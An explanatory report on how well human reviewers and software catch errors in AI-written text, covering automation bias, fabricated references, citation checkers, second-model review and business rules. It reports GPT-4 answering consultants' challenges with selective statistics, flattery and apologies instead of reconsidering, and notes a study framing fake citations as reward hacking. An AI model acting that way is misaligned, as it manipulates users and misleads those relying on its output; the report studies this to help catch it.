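Given the same task, the best radiologist found more than twice as many omissions as the worst. A small business that relies on one person to check everything could have a reviewer as good as the best or as poor as the worst, and probably wouldn't know which it had.

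*For the record*, a review of research on automated note-taking in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may be easier to catch than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's errors usually fit the text around them.

Results are much harder to interpret when researchers haven't planted the errors. Fox and colleagues describe a study across five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If all of the software's findings were correct, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. But the software may have flagged harmless wording, and the researchers published both figures instead of choosing between them.

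### From detection rate to published errors

A business can use its detection rate and its review coverage to estimate how many errors it will publish:

errors published = errors drafted × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly between the checked and unchecked drafts, and that staff correct every error they find without adding new ones.

Suppose a company's drafts for one month contain 30 errors. Staff check half of the drafts and catch 60% of the errors in them:

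30 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 21

If they check every draft at the same detection rate, 12 errors remain:

30 × (1 − 1 × 0.6) = 12

Even staff who read every draft would let 20 errors through at the doctors' detection rate of about one-third. That is almost as many as colleagues would miss if they checked half the drafts and caught 60% of the errors in them. The quarter or so of organisations that say they review all their AI content may therefore still be publishing most of the errors.

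The formula overestimates the number of published errors if staff choose the riskiest drafts to check, and underestimates it if they check the easy drafts and skip the long technical ones.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when a person's own knowledge or a quick check would contradict it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. Much of the evidence therefore comes from machines that don't write prose.

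*Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, describes an older study of software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists a series of mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All of the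 radiologists could see the mammograms, so they had the evidence they needed to reject the wrong suggestions.

The best evidence involving AI text comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

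The doctors with accurate recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. The second figure includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on sound advice, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice:

2 × 76.1% − 90.5% = 61.7%

Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used it. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The course didn't fully protect them from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it may still have helped. The doctors were solving cases rather than proofreading a document, so the results measure the harm from bad advice, not the share of errors a reviewer would catch.

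Fluent, confident text probably makes automation bias worse than a bare number or rating does. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this possibility but found no study that tested it directly.

### Consultants who used GPT-4

In the best-known business experiment, from 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave tasks to 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), some of whom could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. According to BCG, about 90% of those with GPT-4 improved their performance on a creative task, and their work was 40% better than that of colleagues without it.

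The experiment also included a business problem that was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 on this problem were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it, according to *The source list*, an online guide to AI research. Many of the consultants who used GPT-4 could presumably have solved the problem themselves, since their colleagues did. Current models are far stronger and would fail on different problems, so the 19-point figure is now of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because its comparison group shows that a person checking AI can do worse than a person working without it.

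Some of the same researchers later studied what happened when consultants challenged the model. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the study, in which 72 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The team, which included Steven Randazzo and Kate Kellogg, logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person.

Many consultants asked GPT-4 to justify or clarify its recommendation. It typically responded with more statistics and comparisons supporting the same conclusion. If the consultant kept pushing, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but did not change the recommendation. Further questions drew a wider mix of these responses, including phrases such as "You are correct in your assessment".

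A consultant could easily have mistaken this for a successful check, because they had asked a sceptical question and received a detailed answer with figures. But the answer came from the same model as the original claim, and any new figures needed checking too. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* made a simpler version of this mistake by asking ChatGPT whether an invented case was real.

Walsh's article doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds or how many errors they caught, so the study describes a risk without measuring its size. Downes, an education technology researcher, objects that the study tested a model from 2023 and that the investment question may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of the answers GPT-4 defended may have been reasonable. Newer models may change their answers more readily when challenged, but a model that abandons correct answers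 under pressure is no better as a fact-checker. The researchers' advice to verify claims outside the chat avoids both problems.

### Tiredness and rare errors

People probably miss more errors near the end of a long report than at the beginning, but there is little direct evidence of this for AI text. The registration for the Pakistani trial, published by Veeva, lists fatigue during long shifts and reduced vigilance among the suspected causes of automation bias. The trial varied only the accuracy of the advice, so it couldn't test either cause.

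The idea that people become less alert when errors are rare comes from older research on people monitoring equipment, such as radar operators watching for an occasional signal. Errors in AI text can be similarly rare. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians examined nearly 13,000 sentences of AI-written medical summaries and found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47%, or roughly one for every 68 sentences.

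Errors were much more common in the experiments, appearing in 22% of the patient messages, 30% of the later mammogram ratings, and half of the cases given to one group in the Pakistani trial. If people look less carefully when errors are rare, detection rates at work will be lower than in these studies. But mistakes at work have real consequences, which may make people more careful than in a simulation.

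The most direct test of this effect on AI drafts used a model as the reviewer instead of a person. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told the model that 3% of the drafts were faulty when the true figure was 30%, and it made about seven fewer lookups than it did otherwise. The experiment doesn't show that people who expect few errors respond the same way, but they may, and the surveys linking confidence in AI with less critical thinking are consistent with this.

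### Not knowing enough to doubt a claim

Reviewers can also miss an error because nothing they know contradicts it. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) offers some evidence for this, from recordings of 27 people's brain activity as they viewed true and hallucinated AI descriptions. The recordings suggest that people recognise a hallucination partly by comparing what they read with their memories. A reviewer who has never learned the relevant fact has no memory of it to compare with the text.

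Many people look for errors by judging how good the text seems. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of survey respondents who had experienced hallucinations said poor content quality was the main sign. A reviewer relying on that sign could miss a wrong date in a well-written paragraph.

Reviewers with more expertise are somewhat less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology trainees at two levels of training and found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower in the more advanced group. The study included only about 20 trainees, so the true effect could be much smaller. Experience also helped in the mammogram experiment, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

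In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 US adults rated the accuracy of AI answers to general questions. People who enjoy analytical thinking were better than others at recognising major hallucinations but not minor ones, and they were more confident in their ratings. A reviewer who enjoys analytical thinking may therefore approve a subtle error more confidently than a colleague who doesn't.

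### Fake references that passed peer review

A growing number of published scientific papers cite studies that don't exist, even though journals ask experts in the subject to review papers before publication (peer review). Anyone can check whether a cited study exists by searching for its title.

In *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues used software to check the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The software compared each reference with its database record, then searched for suspicious titles in four databases, including Google Scholar. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 4,046 of the 97.1 million references the software could check were fabricated, and 2,810 papers contained at least one.

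The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The last figure must count references, because some papers contain several fabricated ones, although Raconteur reports it as the number of papers affected. In early 2026, one in 277 papers, or about 36 per 10,000, had at least one fabricated reference.

The fake references were hard to recognise by reading. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Each fitted the paper's narrow topic, listed real urologists as authors and was dated 2023 or 2024. Specialists can't remember every recent paper in their field, so an unfamiliar title by a familiar colleague wouldn't seem strange. Their expertise may even falsely reassure them about this kind of error.

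The audit is strong evidence that peer reviewers and editors often don't look up references. CIDRAP also quotes the researchers as saying that about one in four references in medical journals contains some kind of error, which suggests that the habit is older than AI. But the audit doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fake references reviewers removed before publication. The software found no fake references in more than 99% of the papers.

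AI may not have produced all of the fabricated references. According to Practical Neurology, the audit couldn't determine the cause, and deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) are other possibilities. The software was correct for 91% of the references it classed as fabricated, so some of the 4,046 may be real. The researchers didn't measure how many fakes it missed. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who searched for a fabricated reference would have had a good chance of discovering that it was fake.

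At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no post-publication action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

### Showing people the evidence

People judge AI answers better when they can see independent information. Nahar and colleagues divided their participants into three groups. One saw only the AI answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and the third had to run a search. Everyone rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). These were the average ratings:

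| AI answer | No search results | Three results supplied | Participant ran a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated minor hallucinations only 0.32 points below true answers. The gap roughly doubled to 0.62 when the researchers supplied results, and was 0.74 when participants searched for themselves. Supplied results lowered the ratings of false answers about as much as searching did, and took less effort. But searching also made people more confident in true answers.

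The improvement was modest. About 91% of the search results included a correct answer, but people who had those results still rated minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale on average. People can see the evidence without comparing it with each detail of the claim. The ratings can't be converted into a detection rate, because participants never had to decide whether to publish an answer.

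### Highlighting, explanations and warnings

Software can also mark the places where a person should look. In *CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries of medical documents with the originals. For some documents, software flagged information that the summary seemed to have left out. The flags covered 56.7% of the true omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3%, for a total of 79%. By comparison, Fox and colleagues cite a rate of 50.4% from the same study for clinicians reading with the source document.

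The 79% includes every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Clinicians marked only about half of the flags themselves. Each review also had about 25 flags, so someone in a hurry might start dismissing them. The result is encouraging but preliminary, since there were only three clinicians. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes a similar tool for lawyers, which would point out omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony.

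Showing the model's reasoning is less promising. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors often kept a wrong diagnosis or switched to a worse one after a misleading AI reply, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation is more text from the same model, so it doesn't give the reader a separate source to check the answer against.

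Kelley and colleagues list warnings among several designs that, in experiments, often improved error detection, speed or users' opinion of the tool. But people in their survey disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes, and responded better to guidance on checking the results. With an instruction such as "open the source for each statistic", the reader at least knows what to do next.

### What better checking costs in time

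*For the record* reports that editing each AI-drafted medical note took an average of 4.5 minutes in a simulation, and notes that few studies measure review time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that poor drafts can use up the time AI was supposed to save, based on a study that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

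*Counting the Bandages* most clearly measures how much extra lookups help, although the reviewer was again an AI model. Researchers gave it drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as a number with two digits swapped or another company's figure. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

The first lookup helped most because the model picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance would predict. Each later lookup added 8 or 9 percentage points. A person might choose better or worse, but would have the same difficulty spotting errors without lookups, since a figure from the wrong company can look normal on the page.

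Students in the *HalluHard* study took five minutes per lookup to check difficult research claims. At that rate, a business with 20 drafts a week would need less than two hours for a light check of one lookup per draft, and 15 hours for a full check of nine. Most business facts are quicker to verify, especially if the person or tool that wrote the draft has linked each figure to the right page.

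## Can software do the checking?

Software can find most invented sources and many claims that their sources contradict. It also flags a lot of correct text, so a person still has to review the results. Three kinds of tool do different parts of the checking.

| Tool | What it compares | Error it can find | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference checker | Each citation with databases and web pages | A fabricated source | A real source that doesn't contain what the text claims |
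| Support checker | Each claim with the text of its cited source | A misdescribed source | A false claim with no citation, or a mistake in the source itself |
| Second-model review | A whole draft with what another AI model has learned or can look up | A contradiction or a wrong fact | An error that both models make |

### Looking up each reference

GPTZero, whose investigations exposed the faulty EY and KPMG reports, sells a reference checker. Shmatko and Esau, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, explain that the software first finds each citation and splits it into parts such as author, title, date and web address. It sets aside anything it can't check, such as a private letter. It then searches GPTZero's database, outside catalogues and the web for the closest matches, and compares each with the citation part by part.

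Fixed rules determine the verdict from this comparison. A citation is "fake" if its title or authors don't match any source found, and "exists with minor issues" if both match but the year is wrong. Comparing titles takes some judgement, because *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are the same book, but changing one word in another title could make it refer to a different book or one that doesn't exist.

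None of these steps tests whether the source supports the text. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database of court decisions, lists ten fabricated items and seven misrepresented ones for *Mata v. Avianca*. A lookup could have exposed the ten fabrications, but it would not catch a real case that the lawyers had misrepresented.

Some fabricated references pass software checks because they borrow parts of real ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a reference that combined a real paper's catalogue number with invented authors and an altered title. A tool that looked up only the number would find the real paper and approve the reference.

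Court citations are also hard for software to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an AI model with web search, but no legal database, to judge whether citations were real. The model accepted 57% of the legal citations, compared with 34% of the academic and 27% of the medical ones. According to the study, a single search can confirm a case's name without confirming its volume and page number.

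### How accurate are reference checkers?

GPTZero's tool did much better in the company's own test than in outside tests. Two of the outside tests, *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) and *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), come from researchers with competing tools. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools, none of them their own, on 104 references they had verified by hand. The table includes the two that found the most and the fewest bad references.

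| Checker | Who tested it | Bad references found | Good references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Shmatko and Esau | 94% of 52 | 0.5% of 419 |
| GPTZero | Li and colleagues | 67% of 1,122 | 37% of 1,001 |
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues, real-world references | 72% of 467 | 47% of 2,889 |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% of 33 | 51% of 71 |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% of 33 | 28% of 71 |
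| GPT-5.5, a general model | Li and colleagues | 90% of 1,132 | 5% of 1,015 |

Different definitions explain some of GPTZero's misses. Li and colleagues count a reference to a real paper with the wrong year as bad, while GPTZero's rules treat the wrong year as a minor issue. Definitions explain the false alarms less well. In its own test, GPTZero also marked 26 good references as partial matches and 2 as unknown, but counting all 28 as false alarms would raise its false-alarm rate only to about 7%.

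The condition of the references probably matters more. Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 good references in a set they had prepared from clean catalogue entries. On messier, real-world references, it flagged 48% of the good ones. GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 47% between the same two sets. A vendor's accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide to how the tool would perform on a company's own reports.

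Some tests don't measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that its developers tested only on references they knew were fake, so a tool that flagged every reference would get a perfect score.

Nearly all of these tests used academic references, which have large public catalogues. Businesses more often cite news articles, surveys and company web pages, which are harder to look up. İlter's catalogue searches missed some real theses and technical reports, so a checker that treats "not found" as "fake" would wrongly flag them.

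### What false alarms cost

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of good citations. On a list of 100 citations that are all good, it will raise about 5 flags:

100 × 5% = 5

All five are false alarms. Suppose instead that 2 of the 100 citations are fake and the checker finds both. It will also flag about 5 of the 98 good ones, so only 2 of the 7 flags are right. If each lookup takes two minutes, a person can check the 7 flags in 14 minutes, while looking up all 100 citations would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The tool saves about three hours even though most of its flags are wrong.

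The saving shrinks quickly as false alarms rise. At RefChecker's false-alarm rate of 51%, the same list would produce about 50 false flags, so someone would still have to look up half the citations.

Even a low rate of flags creates a lot of work at a large scale. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations in papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference. Checking those flags at two minutes each would take 300 hours.

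Treating software flags as proof of fabrication can produce a badly wrong result. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. In a corrected version in November, İlter found that only 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%, were fabricated. The original software had read the citations from PDF files, where missing spaces joined web identifiers to the words after them. It had also treated pieces of tables as references. None of the 939 references it flagged was fabricated, and it missed all 13 that were.

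### Checkers whose makers count the errors

Charlotin has developed PelAIkan, a reference checker for legal documents. The database of court cases includes sample reports from the tool and offers demonstrations on request, but its description of PelAIkan gives no accuracy figures. Paul Esau of GPTZero helped write both the technical report on the company's checker and the KPMG investigation.

Both makers benefit when the problem looks large. Outsiders can check their counts, but a claim about a tool's accuracy is much harder to check unless the maker publishes the test documents.

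### Detecting AI writing is a different job

Some software estimates whether AI wrote a text, but not whether the text is true. Both people and AI models can report a statistic correctly or invent one. A business that already knows its draft came from ChatGPT learns nothing useful from such a tool. Badalova and Mayr warn that AI-text detectors such as Pangram are unsuitable for judging citations, because these tools don't check whether the references exist.

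AI detection and reference checking are easy to confuse because one company may sell both. GPTZero advertises "over 99% accuracy" at detecting AI-generated posts on the question-and-answer site Quora, but this figure doesn't measure how well it checks references. City AM called GPTZero "an AI detection software" when reporting the company's findings about KPMG's citations.

### Comparing a claim with its source

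A support checker takes a claim and its citation, opens the source, and asks a language model whether the source backs the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that cites a calculus textbook for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The link works and the book covers the subject, but the citation fails the support test because the book defines the series as an infinite sum.

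Models check citations well when someone gives them the right passage from the cited paper. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations paired with such passages. When the models reasoned before answering, they correctly judged whether the citation was right in 95% to 98% of cases. The true figures may be lower, because the paper's separate scores for correct citations are too low to be consistent with these overall results.

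The models were much worse at identifying what was wrong. They had particular trouble when the text overgeneralized a finding, such as by applying a result about Twitter to all social media, and when the source supported only part of a claim. Marketing copy could easily contain both kinds of error. The researchers created most of the test errors deliberately, so errors in real documents may be harder or easier to catch.

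People don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and an AI model judged how well quotations supported 70 medical claims. The two people agreed with each other on 91% of the claims, and the model agreed with one of them on 91% and the other on 89%. Some models are stricter than others. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a human reviewer checked 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that the reviewer had accepted, so a business that used it would have more flagged claims to review.

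A support checker first has to split the text into separate claims, and it can't judge any that it drops at this step. *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-generated legal answers, acknowledges that its test could not detect dropped claims. The checker also needs the right document, such as the terms of sale when checking Tarnside's guarantee.

### Asking a second model to review the draft

In a second-model review, someone gives a finished draft to another AI model and asks for a list of errors. The reviewer can catch contradictions and factual errors in uncited claims. But it may have only its training to check the draft against. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught none of the wrong figures until it could look things up.

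In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in a total of 30 code samples, technical tutorials and presentation scripts generated by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by the same model in a new conversation found 27% of the errors on average, and one by GPT-5.4 found 38% to 40%. One review by each model found a combined 56.7%, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

This doesn't prove that the improvement came from using a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors, close enough to the mixed pair's 56.7% that the gap could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer. The study is small, and the mixed pair was the best of several possible pairings. It still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

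The reviews produced many apparent false alarms. About seven in ten of GPT-5.4's findings matched none of the planted errors, although some may have been other real faults. Models from other companies sometimes flagged real software features as nonexistent, possibly because their training data didn't cover those features. A model that can't search the web could make the same mistake about a product that a shop launched last month.

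### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had made them.

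Using a reviewer from a different model family helps less than businesses might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on the same true and false claims, using the models' internal signals as well as their written answers. In one test based on internal signals, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the signals, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

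The arithmetic shows why. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4% (20% × 20%). Correlation adds to this. For two models with the same error rate, the extra amount is the correlation multiplied by the error rate and by the share they get right:

Correlation of 0.36: 4% + 0.36 × 20% × 80% = 9.8%

Correlation of 0.26: 4% + 0.26 × 20% × 80% = 8.2%

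If each model instead accepted only 10% of false claims, about 4.2% of them would get past both, even with the higher correlation. In this example, a more accurate reviewer therefore helps more than one that differs more from the other model.

Agreement between models is more useful for checking whether a source exists. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten models and found that 95.6% of the works cited by at least three models were real. Models can invent a reference in many ways, so they seldom invent the same one. But three models could all cite a real survey and repeat the same popular misreading of it.

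### What businesses believe about self-checking

Markup AI's *The AI Trust Gap*, published in November 2025, reports that 97% of organisations think AI models can check themselves, but 80% still use manual reviews or spot checks. The company, which sells software that checks and rewrites AI content, argues that models can't audit their own work and that manual review can't keep up.

The 97% is doubtful. A later page gives the share of marketers who think models can check their own work as 45%. The survey had 266 respondents, of whom 135 were marketing or brand leaders and 131 were senior executives. Even if every executive thought so, the total would be about 72%:

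(45% × 135 + 131) ÷ 266 = 72%

The two percentages may be based on different answers, such as "fully" for one and "at least partly" for the other, but the report doesn't explain why they differ.

The 80% is more plausible, though it doesn't measure how much content gets checked because it combines full reviews with spot checks. Some respondents may also trust a model to check tone or grammar but still want a person to check the facts. All respondents worked at technology-focused firms with at least 500 employees, so the survey shows little about what people at small shops or local law firms believe.

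## What should guidance for businesses say?

Good guidance specifies who checks the content and which source that person should open for each kind of claim. Most current rules call less specifically for "review", "oversight" or a "human in the loop", so a business could reasonably believe it had complied even if someone read the text and missed an invented statistic.

### Developers' usage policies

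AI developers set conditions for using their products, and these apply to a two-person firm with a chat subscription as well as to large companies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* adds requirements for high-risk uses, including legal, medical or financial advice. A qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone receives it as advice. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the advice, and the business must tell the recipient that AI helped produce it.

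An earlier version of Anthropic's guidance required "a qualified professional in that field" to review content before it reached consumers. In a 2025 update, Anthropic clarified that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses.

Under the current policy, an accountant who uses Claude to draft a reply about a client's tax deductions has to review the draft. The accountant's blog post about common deductions is probably exempt because it doesn't advise a particular person, although far more people might rely on it than on the reply. A law firm's chatbot that advises people on their own disputes can't meet the requirement, because nobody reviews its live answers before they are sent. A shop's chatbot is harder to classify. Explaining the shop's returns policy is ordinary customer service, but telling a customer what they can claim under consumer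 law is close to legal advice.

OpenAI has a similar condition. Its terms, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, bar tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Neither company's wording specifies what the professional has to do. Licensed lawyers were involved throughout *Mata v. Avianca*, and one of them signed the brief without looking up the cases it cited.

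These policies are also hard to enforce. Anthropic monitors how people use its products and can suspend an account, but it can't see whether an accountant checked the tax rules before emailing a client.

### Rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, ethics guidance published in July 2024, says that how much US lawyers must verify when they use generative AI depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, lawyers must review AI-generated analysis and citations and correct any errors. For other work, they can sometimes check less. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

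This flexibility saves a lot of time on contracts, but it leaves the lawyer to decide, often close to a deadline, how much checking is enough. Past accuracy is also a poor reason to skip a citation check, because a single invented case can lead to sanctions.

The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), issued on 28 May, sets a more precise rule. Anyone signing a court filing in Florida already had to vouch that they had read it, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay. A lawyer who read a brief full of invented cases and believed they were real could honestly vouch for all of that. Since 15 June, the signer has also had to vouch that the legal authorities in the document, such as cases and statutes, "exist and are accurately cited".

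The rule covers people representing themselves, who account for most of the known US decisions about hallucinated material. Courts can impose sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond. The new clause applies regardless of what the signer knew, unlike the clause about good grounds. A judge can still be lenient about an honest mistake, but the signer's only safe course is to look up every authority.

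On the same day, the court barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, which several had done with different wording. Disclosure does little to prevent errors, since a lawyer can disclose using ChatGPT and still cite an invented case. The new rule makes the signer responsible whether a person or a machine made up the citation, which also avoids arguments about what caused an error, like the one over Accenture's agriculture report.

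The rule's phrase "accurately cited" clearly covers a wrong page number, but a lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover citing a real case that doesn't support their point. Requiring the signer to have read the passage they rely on would settle this. The new clause also doesn't cover evidence, such as the invented police testimony in the New Mexico murder appeal. But anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a signer has complied, which is rarely possible with a promise to "review" a document.

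### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires businesses to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* that the Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments, left that date in place, and that the Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes an extension to 2 December that covered only the machine-readable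 marks AI providers must add to the output of systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Under the European Commission's full guidelines (2026), the rule covers texts such as a listed company's report for investors and a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision. A consultant's advice to a client is outside the rule because the consultant hasn't published it. Advertisements and product descriptions are also outside it unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Tarnside's paragraph about water bottles might therefore need a label or a proper review, because it claims that most office workers drink too little.

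The guidelines set a higher standard for human review than most businesses seem to meet. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to examine the substance of the text, and fact-checking is "a minimum requirement". Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy don't qualify. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. A business that followed this rule would have to recheck quotations after an AI edit, and rechecking might have caught some of the errors in Rosenbaum's book.

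"Fact-checking" is still open to interpretation. One editor might open the source of every figure, while another might look up only the claims that seem doubtful. The European Commission expects businesses that haven't joined a recognised code of practice to show how they comply, so the first editor would benefit from keeping notes, although the guidelines' section on human review doesn't call for any.

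A business can also comply by labelling the text as AI-generated instead of checking it. For a website that publishes hundreds of articles a day, a label costs far less than a review. The label warns readers but doesn't remove any invented statistics. Other laws, such as those on misleading advertising, still apply to the text's claims.

### Australia's six practices and consumer law

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) sets out six voluntary practices for Australian organisations:

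1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

The guidance replaced ten "guardrails" from 2024, after businesses asked for something simpler and more practical. It is most useful for chatbots. A business should decide in advance what counts as passing a test, record the results, and get documented approval from the accountable person before launch. The guidance contrasts a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, when an employee can monitor it, with one that answers harder questions around the clock, unmonitored. A hotel could reduce its risk by switching the chatbot off when the front desk closes.

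The practices are less useful for checking drafts because they mainly concern AI systems, whereas a checker has to find errors in individual sentences. A hotel could appoint an accountable manager, keep a register of its AI tools and train its staff, and still publish a blog post recommending a festival that doesn't exist.

Businesses can also easily endorse broad principles without acting on them. The guidance cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices.

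The guidance also lists existing laws that may apply. Misleading AI output could breach the Australian Consumer Law's ban on misleading conduct, and hallucinations could breach its guarantees, such as the guarantee that businesses provide services with due care and skill. An owner can't tell from "due care and skill" how many of a chatbot's transcripts to read, and the same is true of "reasonable care" in *Moffatt*.

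### Instructions that name the act

Telling businesses to "keep a human in the loop" doesn't explain what that person should do. The instructions in this table are based on the errors that businesses failed to catch in the documented cases.

| Item in the draft | What the checker does | What a colleague can verify later |
|---|---|---|
| Court case, study or report | Finds it in an official database or on the publisher's site, and reads the passage that supports the sentence | The link and the passage |
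| Quotation | Searches the speech, transcript or book for the exact words | The matching words |
| Statistic | Finds the figure in the original source and reads what it measures, for whom and when | The figure and its definition |
| Price, guarantee or refund promise | Compares it with the business's current terms | The clause and its date |
| Legal rule | Opens official guidance for the place where the customer lives | The page and its date |

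An employee can follow these instructions without knowing how a language model works, and a manager can test whether the employee did by opening a few of the links. The manager can learn much less from a clean draft, because it looks the same whether someone checked the facts or only the grammar.

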